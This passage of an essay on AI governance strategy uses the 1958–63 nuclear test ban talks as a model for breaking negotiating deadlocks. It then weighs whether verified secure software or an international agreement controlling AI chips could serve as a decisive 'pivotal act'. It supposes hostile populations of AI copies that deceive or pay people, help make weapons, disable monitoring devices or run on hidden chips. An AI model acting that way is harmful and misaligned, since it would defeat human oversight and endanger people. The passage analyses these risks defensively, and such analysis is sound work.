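A better proposal could still save years by removing the point the two sides are stuck on. The nuclear test ban talks that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958 are a good case for checking this. Scientists could detect tests in the air from a distance, but an underground test might look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspections. By early 1963 they wanted at least seven a year, while the Soviets, who suspected spying, offered no more than three. That July the three governments agreed in under two weeks to ban tests everywhere except underground, so the treaty needed no inspections.

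The compromise that ended this long deadlock wasn't new. President Eisenhower had proposed banning only atmospheric tests in 1959. By 1963 the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, which probably did more to produce the agreement than any further analysis. Better seismology might have reduced the number of inspections the Americans thought they needed, but it couldn't have removed the Soviet fear of spies.

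Copies would probably help most when leaders already want an agreement but disagree about facts or methods. They could have several complete drafts ready when a crisis made governments willing to act, which might shorten negotiations from years to months. They might also make governments willing to act sooner by demonstrating a danger convincingly, as Critch hopes laboratories will do. But if the dispute is about who keeps the lead in AI, a better argument may only make it clearer to one side what it would lose.

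### Would either act be decisive?

Secure software alone probably wouldn't meet Arbital's standard for a pivotal act. It would block many attacks and give the leader more time by making its model harder to steal, but a hostile population of copies could still deceive people, pay them or help them make weapons. If no AI could ever get far beyond human level, some of this protection could last, because attackers would never become much cleverer and a correct proof holds however fast they think. But if the ceiling applied only to the project's own model, a smarter rival might find a new hardware fault or a way around the specification.

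An agreement that controlled the world's AI chips could be pivotal, because it could stop future careless projects as well as current ones. But inspectors would have to find much smaller sites as AI software became more efficient, unless those improvements reached a limit. If the computing power needed to run the same copies fell each year to a third of the previous year's, then after five years 1,000 hidden chips could do work that would have taken 243,000 at the start. States can also leave agreements. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

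The two acts would work better together. Governments are more likely to accept monitoring devices if they can check a proof that the software reports only what the agreement allows, and verified software would make the devices harder for hostile copies to disable. Copies might finish much of the design, code and drafting during a three-month lead. Making and installing the devices and persuading the last important government to join would probably take longer, and until then the work would only provide more time.
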